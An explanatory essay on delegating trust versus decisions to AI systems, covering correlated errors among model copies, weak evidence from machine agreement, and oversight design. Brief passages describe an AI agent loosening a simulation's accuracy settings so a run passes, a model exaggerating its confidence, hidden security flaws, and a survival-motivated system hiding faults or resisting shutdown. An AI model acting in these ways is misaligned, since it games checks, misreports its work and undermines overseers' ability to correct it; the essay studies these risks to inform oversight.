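People who write scenarios about the future of AI distinguish between handing over trust and handing over decisions. A principal hands over trust when she puts a system where it could do her serious harm if it were inclined to. She hands over decisions when she lets the system choose what happens, even if it needs her approval for everything but she never refuses.

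Handing over trust and handing over decisions can each happen without the other. A programmer may decide exactly what her software should do and have an AI system write the code. If the system could hide a security flaw she would never notice, she has handed over trust while keeping the decisions. The café owner who capped her manager's orders at 90 litres did nearly the opposite, because the manager chose the amount every day but the cap meant he could do little damage.

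Evidence that an AI system is honest and obedient doesn't show that its principal would be happy with its choices. Suppose a charity's board is choosing a chief executive. One candidate might lie to the board and make himself impossible to dismiss. Another would obey every instruction but has a much greater appetite for risk than the board, and would gradually turn the charity into something its founders didn't want. The board has reason to reject both, but only the first is untrustworthy in the ordinary sense.

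Critics find the distinction unclear. A company's staff could ruin it if they all decided to, yet nobody would normally say that the shareholders had handed over trust to them. One critic preferred to ask how much oversight there is, and how far power is concentrated in one system instead of spread across several competing ones. Another pointed out that a president who makes every decision from briefings written by an AI system may have handed over more than she thinks. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she would keep formal authority while the system had much of the real authority.

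The people who drew the distinction expect powerful organisations to hand over trust too early and decisions too late, though they say they aren't confident of this. An organisation might let AI systems run its computers and design their own successors while requiring a person to approve each routine step. If that person can't judge what she is approving, she slows the work without making it much safer.

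They also disagree about whether a system must be trustworthy before anyone trusts it. One reply was that trusting a system could be right even if there is a serious chance it is working against you, as long as every alternative is worse. The break-even formula supports this in principle, because G and L compare delegation with what would happen otherwise. But the answer then depends heavily on who describes the alternatives, and a person eager to delegate can usually make them sound terrible.

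### How machines differ from human agents

Companies regularly replace an AI model with a different one under the same name, whereas a builder remains the same person even if his habits change over the years. Suppose an office has put 100 invoices a month through a program for two years without a serious error. Those 2,400 invoices would support a failure rate below about one in 800. If the maker replaced the program a month ago, the current version has handled only 100 of them, which support a rate below about one in 33. The older record is still some evidence if the versions are similar, but the Astra models show that a later version can be better at the work and worse at respecting limits.

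Machines can also have very uneven abilities. One quiz question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. An agent worked out the right method, got the arithmetic wrong and answered "carbon" with 93 per cent confidence. A client who heard a human chemist explain the method that well would rarely think to check the arithmetic. People judge each other partly by assuming that related skills go together. That assumption can mislead them about machines, particularly if they carry their opinions from task to task, as Biswas's participants did.

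Copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose a housing association seals forty showers, and each job has a 5 per cent chance of failing. If forty handymen work independently, the association should expect two leaks and has only about a 1 in 70 chance of more than five. If one program chooses the sealant for every flat, with a 5 per cent chance of choosing badly, the average is still two leaks, but there is a 1 in 20 chance that all forty showers leak, which would cost £16,000 at the landlady's prices.

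Agreement between machines can be weaker evidence than it looks. Quiz teams with two AI teammates treated it as a strong signal, and it usually was. But when a team's first answer was wrong and one AI had made the same mistake, the team missed the other AI's correct answer 64.5 per cent of the time. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up a correct one more than 10 per cent of the time, compared with 1.7 per cent overall. The AIs were different agents, though some shared underlying models. Identical copies would agree more often, and their agreement would be weaker evidence.

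Copying also has an advantage. A tester can give a model 3,000 jobs in an afternoon, while the gas fitter needed about twelve years to do as many. The results apply to every copy of that version, provided the model behaves in ordinary use as it did in the test.

DeBardeleben stresses a further difference, which he calls accountability asymmetry. A scientist who hides a fault to make a failed simulation look successful knows she may lose her job. An AI agent asked to rescue the same simulation could loosen the accuracy settings until the run finished, but the agent has no job to lose. Engineers may correct the model afterwards, but the prospect of correction doesn't deter it the way the prospect of dismissal may deter the scientist. If DeBardeleben is right, a principal can't expect a machine to offer much of what the Yamagishis call assurance, or to have the wish to be well thought of that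 Pettit relies on.

One objection is that nobody punishes an autopilot either, because the law holds its makers and operators responsible. DeBardeleben partly agrees, but argues that liability changes an agent's behaviour only if it leads the organisation to restrict the agent's access and review its important actions in advance. Otherwise, it only determines who pays after the damage. He also considers giving AI systems a lasting interest in their own survival or reputation, but warns that such a system might hide its faults or resist being switched off.

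The asymmetry may not be complete, since the language model in *The Confidence Game* did respond to the prospect of fees, though by exaggerating its confidence.

DeBardeleben recommends that the process that proposes an action should never be the only one to approve or audit it. An agent that proposes loosening a simulation's accuracy settings would need approval from a process that isn't also tasked with getting the run to finish. A second copy of the same model would be a poor choice because its approval would add little independent evidence, just as the homeowner learned nothing from a second surveyor who signed whatever the first one wrote.
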